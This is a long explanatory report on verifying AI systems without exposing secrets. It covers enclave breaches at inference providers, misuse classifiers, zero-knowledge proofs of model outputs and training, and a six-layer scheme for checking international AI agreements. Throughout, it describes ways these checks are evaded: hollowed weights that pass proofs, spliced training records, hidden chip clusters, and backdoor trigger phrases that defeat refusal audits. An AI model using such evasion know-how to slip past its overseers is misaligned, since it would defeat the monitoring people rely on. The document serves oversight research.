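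Phala promised in *Private Inference* that a customer's software could verify the enclave "before sending one byte". But according to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, an intruder compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Miller reports that the server was running in a developer bypass mode, and that the attack also depended on a breach of Phala's monitoring dashboard, which lay outside the enclave. The enclave hardware had not failed. The planted secrets from Dragos revealed the breach. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar problems with production traffic passing through software left in bypass mode.

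The promise also depended on someone verifying the enclave. Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many AI providers. These users did not connect to Phala directly, so they presumably relied on OpenRouter to do the verification. OpenRouter removed three providers after the Dragos study but has not named them. Published lists all include Phala but disagree about the other two. Phala's traffic from OpenRouter, which had been 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, stopped after 11 November.

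At NEAR AI, the fault was in the code inside the enclave. An administrative function in SGLang, an open-source package for serving models, had no password, and a second flaw in NEAR AI's own software exposed it to outsiders. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used both flaws to run malicious code. Attestation could not have prevented this, since the unsafe code was part of the approved software.

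NEAR AI disclosed the attack, which outsiders had come close to preventing. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had released since July. In August, its reviewers noticed the missing password, which NEAR AI never set. In September, they noted that a single program separated the administrative functions from the outside world. They missed the flaw in that program and didn't recognize how much damage the exposed function could do.

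Venice offered end-to-end encryption between the user and enclaves run by other companies. KTibow, a researcher who traces which companies serve the models that others resell, found that this encryption did not cover the part of the message that determined who could read the model's answer. That part passed through Venice's own servers, so an insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into those servers, could have read answers meant only for the user. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem.

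Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 audit of a shared component by the firm zkSecurity. He knows of no private inference provider that pays outsiders who find faults in this software. The volunteers could do their work because the code was open, but the companies were relying on people who had no obligation to finish it.

These cases do not show that enclaves are worse than ordinary servers. Together AI and Novita, two other providers that disclosed leaks in November, failed in ways that enclaves are supposed to prevent. ENTER.CO reports that a leaked credential let an outsider download prompts that Together AI had stored, while Novita sent some requests to another company for more than five months. An enclave that discarded prompts and could not send them elsewhere would have made both leaks much harder.

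### The chain of trust

An enclave reduces the number of parties a user has to trust, but the user still has to trust several, including the chip maker. Anyone who obtained the key behind the chip maker's attestations could forge a report for software that was not running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore expect the cloud provider to guarantee that the key has not leaked.

The firmware, which starts the machine before the operating system loads, helps produce the first measurements, so a fault in it can undermine every later measurement. In 2026 Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires that outsiders be able to inspect the firmware. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation to rest on at least two independent vendors, so that one compromised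 manufacturer can't defeat it alone. Apple was still phasing in all the protections during the summer 2026 preview.

The cloud operator cannot read the enclave's memory, but it usually keeps administrative controls that can stop, copy or reconfigure a machine. A fault in these controls can also let attackers in. In June 2026, an attacker used a bug in Phala's cloud interface to change other customers' virtual machines, according to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026). Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that outsiders struggle to verify limits on an operator's access. Amazon had a third party examine the limits on its own staff's access.

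The software's author decides what happens to the prompt inside the enclave. Early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written programs. Newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine and run ordinary software, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains. Developers can therefore include large packages such as SGLang, along with any faults those packages contain. Few users can judge such code, so they also depend on an auditor. The NEAR AI and Venice cases suggest that this is currently among the weakest parts of these services.

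Researchers with physical or privileged access have recovered signing keys from commercial processors. Intel and AMD generally exclude attacks that require physical access from the protections they claim for their enclaves, and rely on the data centre's security to prevent them. This is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company and fears hackers, but it is a poor basis for oversight if the company under inspection owns the data centre, because that company would have physical access to the processors.

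Apple includes physical attackers in its threat model. It photographs each server's components at high resolution, seals the server with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. Another proposed defence is to prove where a machine is located. A trusted party records which processors are installed in a known data centre, and the user's software rejects reports from any other processor, even if the signature is valid. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its service, which could support such a check. Proof of location would stop someone who extracted a key from a processor at home, but not a data centre owner who tampered with a registered machine.

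France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, found in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that enclaves provide significant extra protection when used correctly, but have known vulnerabilities and lack security certifications.

### Screening for misuse without reading prompts

If a provider's staff cannot read prompts, they cannot look for customers who are using the model to break into computers or develop biological weapons. The provider can instead run an automated classifier inside the enclave, where the text is readable, and release only the verdict. This is fairly simple for a single prompt, but some misuse is visible only across many prompts. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 documented an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions, according to Help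 Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). To detect such a pattern, a classifier has to retain earlier prompts and link the ones that belong together, and Apple's design deliberately prevents both.

Anthropic at first resolved this conflict in favour of monitoring by keeping business customers' prompts for 30 days, starting with its model Claude Fable 5. Banks and other regulated firms understood the reason but could not use the model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed similar compromises, in which the customer keeps control of the stored prompts and automated systems search them.

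OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in August and began introducing it in September. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which prompts stay on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity and can act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and may share the text to appeal. The one exception is that OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for its staff to review.

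Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November. Encrypted records stay in the customer's cloud account, and alerts go to the customer's security team without the prompts or answers. The customer holds the keys but cannot read the stored records directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The protection does not automatically cover some other stored data, such as uploaded files and sessions with Anthropic's managed agents.

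Sending the alert to the customer works well against an outsider with a stolen password. It does little if the customer is misusing the model, unless the provider also acts. OpenAI's version handles customer misuse better, but OpenAI then has to judge an account without seeing the evidence, and an innocent customer may have to disclose confidential text to clear itself.

A customer who controls the storage and its audit logs can see when the provider's systems read the records, but not what those systems do with them. Attestation could help. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards as well as privacy. An outsider could use attestation to confirm which classifier was running and, with access to the code around it, that only a short verdict could leave the enclave. The provider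 would probably want to keep the classifier itself secret, since publishing it would help people evade it. The allow-list from the Gemini evaluations partly addresses this.

Even a perfect attestation would not show whether the classifier catches misuse. An evaluator could test that by opening ordinary accounts, sending harmless imitations of an attack and counting the alerts, much as Dragos tested privacy with planted secrets. It would be harder to discover what else the classifier looks for. A provider could add political speech to the list of risks, on its own initiative or under government pressure. Attestation would show that the classifier had changed, but an outsider would need the right to inspect the new version to find out how.

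## Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models and their training

Unlike an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof does not require the overseer to trust the hardware. The developer can run its model on any machine and send a short file showing that the result follows from its secret weights. However, producing the proof takes a lot of computing. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) timed six such systems in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Where comparison was possible, producing a proof took about 90 to 11,000 times as long as the calculation itself.

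### How a developer proves a statement about secret weights

The developer first commits to the weights. These systems use commitments that the developer can open at a single point, with evidence that the value there is consistent with everything else it committed to. An ordinary hash would also fix the file, but the developer could use the hash only by disclosing the whole file.

The developer then rewrites the model's calculation as a large set of equations, or constraints, in whole numbers modulo a large prime. If the model multiplies a weight w by an input x, one constraint is w × x = y, where y is an intermediate value. The developer runs the model, fills in all the intermediate values and commits to those it will need later. It must then convince the auditor that every constraint holds without showing her the values.

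Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol, published in 1992, lets an auditor check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer claims that the secret numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. It splits them into two pairs, 3 + 5 = 8 and 2 + 7 = 9, and sends the auditor the straight line 8 + X, which equals 8 at X = 0 and 9 at X = 1. She checks that 8 + 9 = 17, picks a random number, say 4, and calculates that the line equals 12 at X = 4. The developer must now show that the secret numbers, extended to X = 4 in the same way, also add up to 12. The line from 3 to 2 reaches −1 there and the line from 5 to 7 reaches 13, and −1 + 13 = 12. This round reduces a claim about four numbers to a claim about two, and another round reduces it to a claim about one, which the developer proves by opening its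 commitment to the secret numbers at the randomly chosen point.

A developer who claimed 18 would have to send a different line, and two different lines cross at most once. Unless the auditor's random number happened to fall on the crossing, the error would carry into the next round, and the auditor would detect it when the developer opened the commitment. Real systems often draw the random number from about 2^255 possibilities, so the chance of hitting the crossing is negligible. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a billion terms take only 30 rounds.

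This simple version leaks information because the auditor learns the 8 and the 9. A zero-knowledge version hides the messages behind random masks. The developer can also replace the auditor's random numbers with hashes of its own earlier messages, which produces a file that anyone can check later. Short proofs are not always zero-knowledge, but Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely short. A developer with secret weights therefore needs to know whether a "ZK" proof actually hides them.

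### Why neural networks are slow to prove

AI chips get their speed from low-precision arithmetic, typically on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Proof systems use whole numbers that can be 256 bits wide, so the chip needs many small operations to multiply two of them. The developer also has to convert the model to whole numbers, for example by multiplying every weight by 2^14 and rounding, so that 0.3 becomes 4,915. The proof then applies to this rounded copy, which may behave slightly differently from the original, as the compressed Llama model did in the Cambridge enclave prototype.

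Some steps in a neural network use operations other than addition and multiplication. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into probabilities. The usual solution is to publish a table of permitted input-output pairs and prove that every pair the model used appears in it. These lookups are slow to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing finished language models in which softmax takes 56 to 64 percent of the proving time.

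The prover must also account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more space than the weights. According to Xia and colleagues, one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time. In their test of a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of text, the step exceeded the memory of a 40-gigabyte chip.

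Specialized hardware will help, but probably less than its makers' figures suggest. One design that Xia and colleagues reviewed ran the sumcheck part almost eight times faster but sped up the whole proof by a factor of at most 1.64, because other parts then became the bottleneck. Only three of the twenty designs in their review had been tried on a neural network, and none on a language model.

### Proving that an output came from a model

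A developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a certain model produced a certain output, that a model was trained on certain data by a certain procedure, or that a trained model has a certain property. These claims are easy to confuse, but proving one does not establish the others.

A proof about an output protects a customer whose provider might secretly substitute a cheaper model. The best-known system is zkLLM (2024), which proves one pass of a text through a language model. The zkLLM paper reports 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues ran a revised version of the public code on a 7-billion-parameter model and needed 47.8 seconds for one layer, or about 25 minutes for all 32. They used a different chip and settings, so this is not a failed replication, but it suggests that 803 seconds is not a reliable figure for planning.

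A chatbot's answer is harder to prove than a single pass through the model, because the model generates it one token at a time. DeepProve, a 2026 system that proves a whole generated text at once, proves at most 86 tokens a minute for a model with 270 million parameters. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on one H100 GPU. That would be about 37 times as fast, on a much larger model, but the claim comes from a company blog post that has not been peer reviewed.

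A valid proof shows that the output came from the committed weights, but not that the model is effectively as large as advertised. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), which Xia and colleagues cite, demonstrates that a provider can keep the advertised architecture and number of parameters but still pass the proof with weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model.

Software can also lack the guarantees of the protocol it implements. Xia and colleagues found that the revised zkLLM code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so they could change the weights and the proof would still verify. This was a limitation of the code, not the protocol, but an auditor who ran the code would have had no warning.

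### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training has to cover much more. In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples, then the training algorithm computes how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts the weights. The prover has to show that all three parts of every step followed the declared procedure.

Kaizen (2024) generates zero-knowledge proofs of training for VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about 10 million parameters. Proving each training step takes 882 seconds, so a run of 10,000 steps would take about 102 days if the prover handled them one after another. ZkAudit (2024), designed for audits that reveal neither the data nor the model, takes 328 seconds per step on a network about a third that size.

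More recent work avoids much of this computation by proving only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the trainer commits to the training data by hashing each example with its source and licence, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains (a Merkle tree). Before training, the trainer publishes this hash, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the rules, including the learning rate and any quotas on types of data. The proof for each step shows that the batch came from the committed data and that the update followed the rules, within a stated rounding error. It also links the models before and after the step, so the trainer cannot leave a step out.

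The system then merges the proofs of all the steps into one file of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second. When Akgül and colleagues altered the learning rate, the proof failed. The fine-tuned models had 2 to 3 percent higher perplexity, the standard measure of error in predicting text, than ordinary ones.

They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list the size of their base model as not reported, and proving time depends heavily on size. VeriLoRA, a rival system from 2026, took 327 seconds per step when Xia and colleagues ran it on a model with 13 billion parameters. Neither system proves anything about how the developer trained the base model, and most of a language model's abilities come from that training.

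### Proving a property of the finished model

Liang and colleagues, who published zkLLMPoT in October 2026, skip the training process altogether. The auditor first chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores. The developer commits to the weights. Only then does the auditor reveal the texts she wants to test, and the developer runs the model on them, reports the score and proves that it is correct. The order matters because a developer who knew the texts in advance could train the model to do well on them. In symbols, the proof shows that

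v = L(f(θ, S)),

where θ stands for the committed weights, S for the auditor's texts, f for the model's calculation and L for the scoring rule. The default rule measures how well the model predicts each next token. An auditor could instead compare the scores on texts about two groups of people, or look for a suspiciously good score on one particular text, which may be a sign that the model memorised it.

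The "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training", which is misleading because the system certifies only a result that a checkpoint achieves, not how the checkpoint was produced. For example, a developer might claim to have trained a model on licensed medical papers. Liang and colleagues cite research in which training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could therefore choose fresh medical passages and ask for proof of a loss below 1.1. However, a stolen model or one trained on pirated papers could pass just as easily.

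Leaving out the training history greatly reduces the computation a proof needs, because the amount no longer depends on the number of training steps. The figures below come from Akgül and colleagues for their own system, from Liang and colleagues for Kaizen, ZkAudit and zkLLMPoT, and from Xia and colleagues for the rest. A dash marks a detail missing from these comparisons. The systems differ in precision, security level and text length, so the table shows orders of magnitude and not a ranking.

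| Claim | System and model size (parameters) | Hardware | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | zkLLM, 13 billion | One A100 (40 GB) | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | – | Under 200 kB | – |
| Training | Kaizen, 10.1 million | – | 882 s per step | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB | – |
| Training | ZkAudit, 3.5 million | – | 328 s per step | 0.006 s | 9 kB | – |
| Training | Verifiable Fine-Tuning, size not reported | 2–4 GPUs (80 GB each) | 16.8–31.2 s per step | 0.18 s for the whole run | 4.1 MB for the whole run | Instruction data, a small part synthetic |
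| Training | VeriLoRA, 13 billion | One A100 (80 GB) | 327 s per step | 47 s per step | – | – |
| Property | zkLLMPoT, 1.1–1.5 billion | One A100 (40 GB) | 41–59 s for 512 tokens | 0.4 s | 17–20 MiB | Synthetic |
| Property | zkLLMPoT, 13 billion | One A100 (40 GB) | 131 s for 512 tokens | Under 0.5 s | – | Synthetic |

Liang and colleagues obtained the zkLLMPoT times by timing the main operations separately, on made-up numbers in the dimensions of real models, and adding up the results, rather than by timing complete audits. The times also leave out the commitment to the weights, which takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would need about a day and a half on one chip. This would be tolerable because the developer makes the commitment only once per checkpoint.

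Unlike in the Gemini evaluations, the auditor has to show the developer her test, and the developer can train its next model on it. This is a more serious drawback. The system also scores only texts that the auditor supplies, but many safety tests depend on what the model writes. To cover those tests, the developer would have to prove the computation behind a whole generated answer, at roughly DeepProve's speed.

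### Cheaper checks

An auditor can avoid most of the work by checking only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the weights and every intermediate value, again using Merkle trees. The auditor picks one neuron in the output layer at random. The provider reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the auditor checks the arithmetic. She then picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, until she reaches the input.

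They first considered checking isolated neurons, but found that two different models often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass the wrong model. Following a path back from the output avoids this problem. The method reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. It distinguished two image classifiers, one trained on dogs and cats and the other on dogs and squirrels, even on images of dogs. It also distinguished variants of the language model Llama-2-7B. Several attempts to forge convincing intermediate values failed.

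The method gives up some secrecy and certainty for this speed. The provider reveals some real weights at each audit, so the method is not zero-knowledge, and repeated audits would reveal more of the model. It is also much better at catching a provider that swaps in another model than one that tampers with a single value. If a provider changes one neuron in a layer of 10,000, a random path has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing through it. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method where customers send many queries and a provider has much to lose from being caught, conditions that fit a commercial service better than a state hiding a violation.

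In another arrangement, two servers run the same model. If their answers differ, a referee narrows the dispute to the first step on which they disagree and checks only that step. This works as long as one of the servers is honest, but it requires giving a second operator a copy of the weights, which most developers refuse to do.

Another option is to use an enclave only for checking. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), Jin and colleagues have the developer fine-tune a model on ordinary hardware and commit to intermediate results. An enclave later recomputes randomly selected blocks and compares the results. Others have proposed re-running samples of much larger training runs. Xia and colleagues report that Jin and colleagues' method slows training by 11 to 36 percent, compared with a factor of thousands for VeriLoRA. But the method again requires trusting the chip, can miss a deviation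 in a block that nobody recomputes, and needs a lot of storage. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the developer has to keep 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples, so fine-tuning on 200,000 examples would fill roughly 17 to 30 terabytes.

These methods seem a better choice than a full proof for an overseer who expects carelessness or ordinary commercial cheating. A full proof makes more sense for a single high-stakes question where neither side accepts the other's hardware and a wait of minutes or hours does not matter.

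### Facts that the equations leave out

These proofs cover only the model that the developer committed to. As with the Gemini evaluations, the developer may be running a different one elsewhere. Attaching a proof to every answer would prevent the developer from serving a different model to customers who check the proofs, and the Cambridge audit design is meant to achieve the same result with fewer resources. Neither would reveal a second model that the developer uses only internally, or a copy of the weights on someone else's servers.

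Proofs about training data have a similar gap. Allen and colleagues point out that a cryptographic system can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Likewise, Akgül and colleagues can prove that every example came from the committed dataset and carried a permitted licence label, but not that whoever entered the label did so correctly. They simulated a rule that limits medical examples to 5 percent of each pass through the data. The proof counts only examples tagged as medical, so a trainer could exceed the limit by leaving off the tag. The dataset may also be an incomplete record of what shaped the model. If a different model, trained on pirated books, wrote some of the examples, the books will not appear in the commitment.

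Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate is evidence about one stated property, not a general guarantee of safety. Suppose an auditor proves that a model assigns a high probability to refusing 500 dangerous requests. The model may still comply when someone rewords them, or when a prompt contains a trigger phrase the auditor doesn't know.

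## The six-layer proposal for verifying rules on large-scale AI

A zero-knowledge proof covers only the model the developer submits. If two rival states agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know that the other was not training a second model somewhere else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an overseer could look for false declarations and missing ones. RAND, an American research institute, released the study as a working paper before peer review. It draws on earlier proposals and interviews with 18 experts.

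Baker and colleagues plan for a government whose chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers may all be helping it cheat. This removes most of the usual reasons for trusting an enclave.

Baker and colleagues build on a 2023 scheme by Yonadav Shavit, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises. Software built into each AI chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights, hash it, and store the hash or send it to a server that the overseer trusts. Inspectors would later collect the logs from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's account of the training. Shavit thought zero-knowledge proofs were too inefficient for this, and proposed running the checks on a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues extend the idea from training to deployment and look for ways to verify both without relying on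 the developer's own chips.

### Declared and undeclared computing

The proposal covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the work of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. Anyone who owned or used that much would have to declare the chips and what they did, including the weights, data and code. These are a developer's most valuable secrets, so the declarations would go into an enclave or a sealed cluster, and the overseer would receive only the results of agreed tests. The overseer would then have to establish four things:

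1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large job.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared collection of chips.

If all four hold, every large use of AI chips complies. A state that wants to cheat will target the check it is most likely to evade, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. For example, a 99 percent chance of catching a false training record helps little if a hidden data centre has a 70 percent chance of escaping notice.

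Most of this machinery stays the same whatever the rule is. It could support a ban on certain training data, a compulsory safety test or a promise to share a model with other countries. Some rules need less of it. For example, a cap on how many chips a state may own requires only the search for undeclared chips, since it doesn't matter what the declared ones are doing. Baker and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether a given rule makes anyone safer.

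The six-layer proposal involves counting chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to count. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules aimed at these chips would therefore affect few people outside AI.

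### The six layers

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar methods that could in principle carry out all four checks on their own. One layer is built into the AI chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on people.

**Security features in chips** would give the most direct view. Secure boot allows only approved system software to run on a chip. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code, data and weights produced which result. A protected counter would show if the prover had thrown a certificate away. An enclave could then test the recorded material and give the overseer only the verdict. To deal with undeclared clusters, the chips could also require a periodic licence and slow down without one.

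The PAL\*M prototype already produces signed evidence of this kind for jobs on a single GPU. A treaty would need software that recognises weights and data even when the prover has disguised them, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. It would also need chips that are much more secure. The known weaknesses of enclaves matter more when the prover holds the hardware and may have designed it. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip. Replacing 4 million GPUs, roughly the number NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

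**Network taps** copy a sample of the data that passes between chips or servers. A processor that both sides trust compares the sample with what the declared job should have produced, so the overseer never sees the traffic. Taps between individual chips would capture the most data, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their fastest and most proprietary connections. Taps between servers are easier to add but capture less. A tap handling 100 gigabytes a second would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it can keep only a fraction of the data. Nobody had a method for showing from such traffic that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

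**Analog sensors** measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. The readings show how hard a chip worked and roughly what kind of job it was doing. They reveal little about the model or the data, but have a larger margin of error. Sensor readings cannot establish whether a declared training run is genuine, so this layer combines them with re-running parts of the work. Precise accounting might require one sensor per chip, which means making and installing millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less exact.

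A tap or sensor could itself be a spying device, and the prover could tamper with it to produce false readings. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that all parties have examined, putting the devices in tamper-evident cases, keeping them off the internet, and dismantling a random sample. Arms inspectors face the same problems with their equipment.

**Whistleblower programmes** rely on the large number of people who would have to keep a secret. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and omit many others, such as data-centre staff. In the proposal, a developer would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the overseer controls. All visits would last the same length of time, so a long conversation would not expose an informant. An employee could read the company's confidential declarations on a screen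 that neither side's officials can see, and report only whether they match what she knows.

In **interviews**, the same kinds of employees answer agreed questions, in the hope that a false story will contain inconsistencies. Limiting the questions protects the company's secrets. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews far more powerful, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

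**National intelligence** covers human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. It works without the prover's cooperation but, unlike the other layers, has no agreed limits on what the overseer learns. A smaller country might also have to trust a larger one's account of the findings.

The layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because a state might confine a violation to a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. There may also be fewer witnesses as AI systems take over more of the research.

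Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic. A small, loyal team is a good defence against whistleblowing, interviews and human spies, so these three methods would often fail together. If each had an even chance of missing a violation and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only one time in eight, but overlapping failures would raise that chance. The technical layers also share a dependence, because each needs a computer that both sides trust to analyse what it collects.

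### Following one training run

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. At regular intervals during the run, it saved a checkpoint and sent the overseer a commitment to that checkpoint and to the data used since the previous one.

Afterwards, the overseer selects pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, the developer loads the earlier checkpoint, the data and the training code into the trusted cluster. The cluster repeats that stretch of training and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The overseer supplies the cluster's chips and guards them against tampering. The developer controls everything that leaves the room, so it can limit the output to a few agreed bits, such as "match" or "no match". The same cluster can test the finished model against the rules.

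An honest run may not match exactly because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and GPUs do not always add in the same order. When a model is only answering questions, whole-number arithmetic and fixed random seeds can remove the variation. For training, the overseer has to allow some difference. In a few experiments, the natural variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, but it is uncertain whether this holds for the largest runs.

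A match also doesn't prove that the training happened as declared, because a developer might construct a false record that passes the re-run. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the developer start from random weights and use the data in a random order, without being able to choose either. They also proposed testing whether each checkpoint fits the data it was most recently trained on especially well, as a real one should. These checks have had only limited testing, and a fixed random order does not suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates training data as it goes.

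The overseer must still ask whether this run kept all 10,000 chips busy. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe is to calculate

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. The 10,000 chips provided 21.6 million chip-hours over the 90 days. Suppose the declared operations would take all 21.6 million at 40 percent utilisation, and the overseer accepts the 40 percent figure. If the developer's engineers actually achieved 50 percent, the run took only about 17.3 million chip-hours. The other 4.3 million equal 2,000 chips working for the full 90 days, which may be enough for a large-scale violation.

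If the overseer assumed 50 percent utilisation and an honest developer managed only 40, the same 4.3 million chip-hours would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues prefer this error because it raises a false alarm rather than concealing a violation. They suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping honest developers reach it. Power measurements could provide another check, because a job that runs differently from its description may draw power differently.

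### How many segments to check

If a share *f* of the training segments is false and the overseer checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a fraction *f* of segments is false, each check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that all *k* checks miss the false ones is (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 1 percent of segments false and 300 checks, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the overseer has about a 95 percent chance of catching the developer. The number of checks needed does not grow with the length of the run. In a run of 100,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat only 0.3 percent of the computation.

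The formula holds only if the developer committed to every segment before the selection and could not predict which ones would be chosen, and if false segments always fail the test and honest ones always pass. If a false segment failed only half the time, the chance of detection would fall to 78 percent, and the overseer would need about 600 checks to bring it back to 95 percent. If one honest segment in a thousand failed by accident, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 26 percent of the time. The overseer should therefore ask further questions about a single mismatch before treating it as a violation.

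The share of false segments may also be tiny. A developer could join the records of two different runs, so that only the segment at the join was false. In a record of 10,000 segments, checking 300 at random would find the false one 3 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues recommend adding a low-compute test on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights.

### Hidden data centres, distributed training and better algorithms

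The overseer could look for hidden data centres by tracking a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction. This is feasible partly because few factories can make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen as of 2023, according to Ansari). But a chip registry would begin with gaps, because owners would have to account for older chips retrospectively, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale smuggling to countries under American export controls. Satellite images can suggest where to look, but they are unreliable against a state that hides its buildings well.

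Chips could also help to show where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method can identify the region a chip is in, but not the building, and it does not show what the chip is doing.

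Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training. Baker and colleagues treat scattered chips under one owner as a single cluster, so spreading them out would not create a legal exemption. Inspections for large buildings would work less well, but tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers could still help. If thousands of ordinary consumer devices could handle the training, the layers based on AI chips would fail, and the overseer could only hope that one of the many participants talked. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a July workshop includes one that examines how far distributed training threatens the control of computing and suggests countermeasures.

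Better algorithms are a more fundamental problem because they reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. Ansari also points to distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, and to models that gain ability by doing more computation when they answer. Both weaken a rule that counts only the operations used in training. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computing will hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most capable systems while societies prepare defences against abilities that will later become cheap. If preparing those defences took too long, states could restrict chip production to slow the spread of computing power, and perhaps also restrict the most expensive experiments on algorithms.

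*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover computing, algorithms and data together, so that progress in one could not offset limits on another. The argument is sound if the aim is a lasting halt. But research on algorithms leaves far fewer physical traces than a data centre does, so overseeing it would probably mean much closer scrutiny of what individual researchers do.

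### What was available in 2026

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware-related methods for governing AI. The table gives examples, and more demanding versions of some of them appear at other levels.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near term | Chip registries, software-based location checks, identity checks on cloud customers |
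| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, attestation of large training jobs, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments sign cryptographically |

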